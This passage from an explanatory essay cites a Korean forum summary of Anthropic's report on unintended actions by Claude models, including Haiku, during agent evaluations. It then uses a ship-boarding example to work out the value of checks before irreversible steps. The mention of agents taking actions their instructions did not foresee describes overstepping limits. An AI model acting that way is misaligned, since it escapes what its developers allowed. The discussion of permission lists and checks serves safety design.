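Clearer instructions would also help. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports Anthropic's view that stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. The company also notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it combines alignment training with classifiers and other defences. Haiku's instructions listed forbidden actions but omitted the one that caused trouble. A list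 of permitted actions is safer because the agent has to stop when it meets something its developer didn't foresee, although it will also stop at many harmless things.

The operation against the ship had reversible stages too. A commander can recall aircraft, wasting some fuel and perhaps causing some alarm, but can't undo an armed boarding. Officials found the error after the aircraft had been sent but before any boarding. A required check of the original evidence between those two steps would have made the discovery less dependent on luck.

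Such a check is worthwhile even when the claim is probably true. Let p be the probability that the cargo is dangerous, B the benefit of stopping a dangerous shipment and H the harm of boarding a harmless ship. Without a check, boarding is better than doing nothing if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Suppose B is 1, H is 4 and p is 85%. Boarding immediately has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, so it is better than doing nothing. A check that is always right would let the commander board only when the cargo was dangerous, for an expected value of 0.85. The check is therefore worth 0.6, far more than the effort of reading a manifest and calling a specialist.

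This assumes the ship will still be within reach when the check is finished. If it is about to enter port, waiting may mean losing a real shipment, so doing nothing is not the safe default that it is for a web form. A commander can prepare by deciding in advance who will examine the original evidence and having them start when the aircraft take off.
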